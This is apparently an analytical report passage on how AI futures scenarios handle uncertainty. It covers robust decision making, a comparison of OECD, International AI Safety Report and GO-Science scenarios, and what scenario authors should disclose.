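Some planners try to avoid the probabilities by looking for a choice that turns out acceptably in many different futures, an approach called robust decision making. Analysts typically run each option through a computer model many times under different assumptions and note the conditions in which it fails. They then change the option and test it again.

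Suppose the benefits agency will accept no option that could lose more than 2 million euros. That rules out the ten-year contract, which could save 3 million but could also lose 9 million. A two-year contract would save 1 million if claims stay level and lose 1 million if they triple, so it is acceptable. The agency can reach this decision without estimating how likely claims are to triple.

The safer choice has a cost, as Page and colleagues point out about policies that suit every scenario. If the chance of tripling were only 5%, the ten-year contract would save 2.4 million on average and the two-year contract 0.9 million. By choosing the two-year contract, the agency would give up an average of 1.5 million in savings to protect itself against an unlikely future. Whether that is worth it depends on how unlikely that future is, so the planners still need the probability they wanted to avoid.

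The problem is more serious when none of the scenarios includes what actually happens. For example, claimants' agents might discover phrases that make the drafting program approve false claims, and the agency might pay out 20 million euros before anyone notices. The two-year contract would do no better here than the ten-year one. The agency had varied the number of claims when it tested the contracts, but had never included dishonest ones. Ten thousand more runs of the same model would not have helped, because they would have varied only what the model already contained.

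A real set of five scenarios from GO-Science has a comparable gap, since none of them combines highly capable AI with low adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but it warns that this combination could occur, for example because of legal or cultural barriers. A ministry that tested a retraining programme only against the five scenarios could conclude that very capable AI always brings heavy job losses, and prepare for unemployment that doesn't occur because adoption is low.

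Planners can reduce the danger by starting from the plan and asking outsiders what would ruin it. A fraud investigator might have thought of the false claims within minutes. The agency can also keep some money and trained staff uncommitted, which helps with surprises.

### How official bodies state their uncertainty

Governments and international organisations now publish AI scenarios of their own, and they avoid saying how likely each one is.

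| | OECD | *International AI Safety Report* | GO-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Scenarios for 2030 | Four | The OECD's four | Five |
| Likelihood of each | Not assigned | "Little expert consensus" on the likeliest | Outside the study's scope |
| Least capable AI | Roughly as capable as in 2025 | Roughly as capable as in 2025 | Substantially more capable than in 2026 |

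Hobbs and colleagues write that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of their four scenarios, but it doesn't follow that all four are about equally likely. The predictions for 2030 that they collected from experts are a better clue to likelihood. These matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues, though the experts had little confidence in their predictions and some thought more extreme outcomes plausible.

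Bengio and colleagues also give no probabilities for the scenarios, but they quote numerical forecasts on narrower questions. Some of these soon looked outdated. They cite experts who saw an even chance that AI would score 55% on part of the mathematics test FrontierMath by 2027. Todd reported a score of 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, though perhaps not on exactly the same problems. When a precise forecast turns out too low, readers can see how far to adjust, which they can't do when a scenario is only called "plausible".

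GO-Science puts likelihood outside its scope and says that its scenarios are not predictions. But its first key finding, that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", is a confident prediction. That prediction may well be right. The OECD paper, published four months earlier, had treated a halt in progress at roughly the 2025 level as plausible, and by June GO-Science no longer included that scenario. Readers would have learned more if GO-Science had stated how probable it thought a halt was.

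The three documents are also less independent than they look, so their agreement is partly repetition. The Safety Report took its scenarios from the OECD. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and GO-Science cites the Safety Report as evidence.

### What authors should disclose

Readers could judge scenarios more fairly if authors stated what type of scenario they had written. GO-Science does this plainly, as did the earlier edition of its report, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presents the scenarios as a way to find a course of action that would work under a range of conditions.

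Scenarios should state when their authors stopped taking in new information, as well as when they were published. GO-Science developed its first scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, when much of the evidence was old. Hobbs and colleagues state that their analysis of capabilities uses information up to October 2025, so readers know that it leaves out AI developments in 2026.

Authors also need to say what they held fixed. GO-Science assumes that the British government does not intervene, so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. Its scenario of mass unemployment is therefore not a forecast for Britain, since a government would presumably respond. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a section on assumptions in every scenario, so readers don't have to infer them.

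Few authors rank the steps in their scenarios by confidence. Lifland did so for *AI 2027*, but only in interviews that most readers of the scenario will never see. Hobbs and colleagues come close by listing evidence for and against each scenario. For "Progress accelerates", the evidence in favour includes programmers' wide use of AI, and the evidence against includes a possible shortage of energy and computing power.

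Finally, authors should say in advance what would change their minds, because afterwards almost any event can seem to fit the story. A note of five or six sentences is enough. For the invented story about the AI company, it might read:

> This scenario is exploratory. We finished it in December 2026, using information up to October, and assumed no war over Taiwan and no new laws on AI research. We are most confident that companies will give AI longer projects and least confident that they will stop hiring. We estimate a 25% chance that AI will do nearly all the research at a leading company by the end of 2030, by this route or any other. If, by the end of 2027, no independent test has shown AI completing month-long projects, we will lower that estimate to about 11%.
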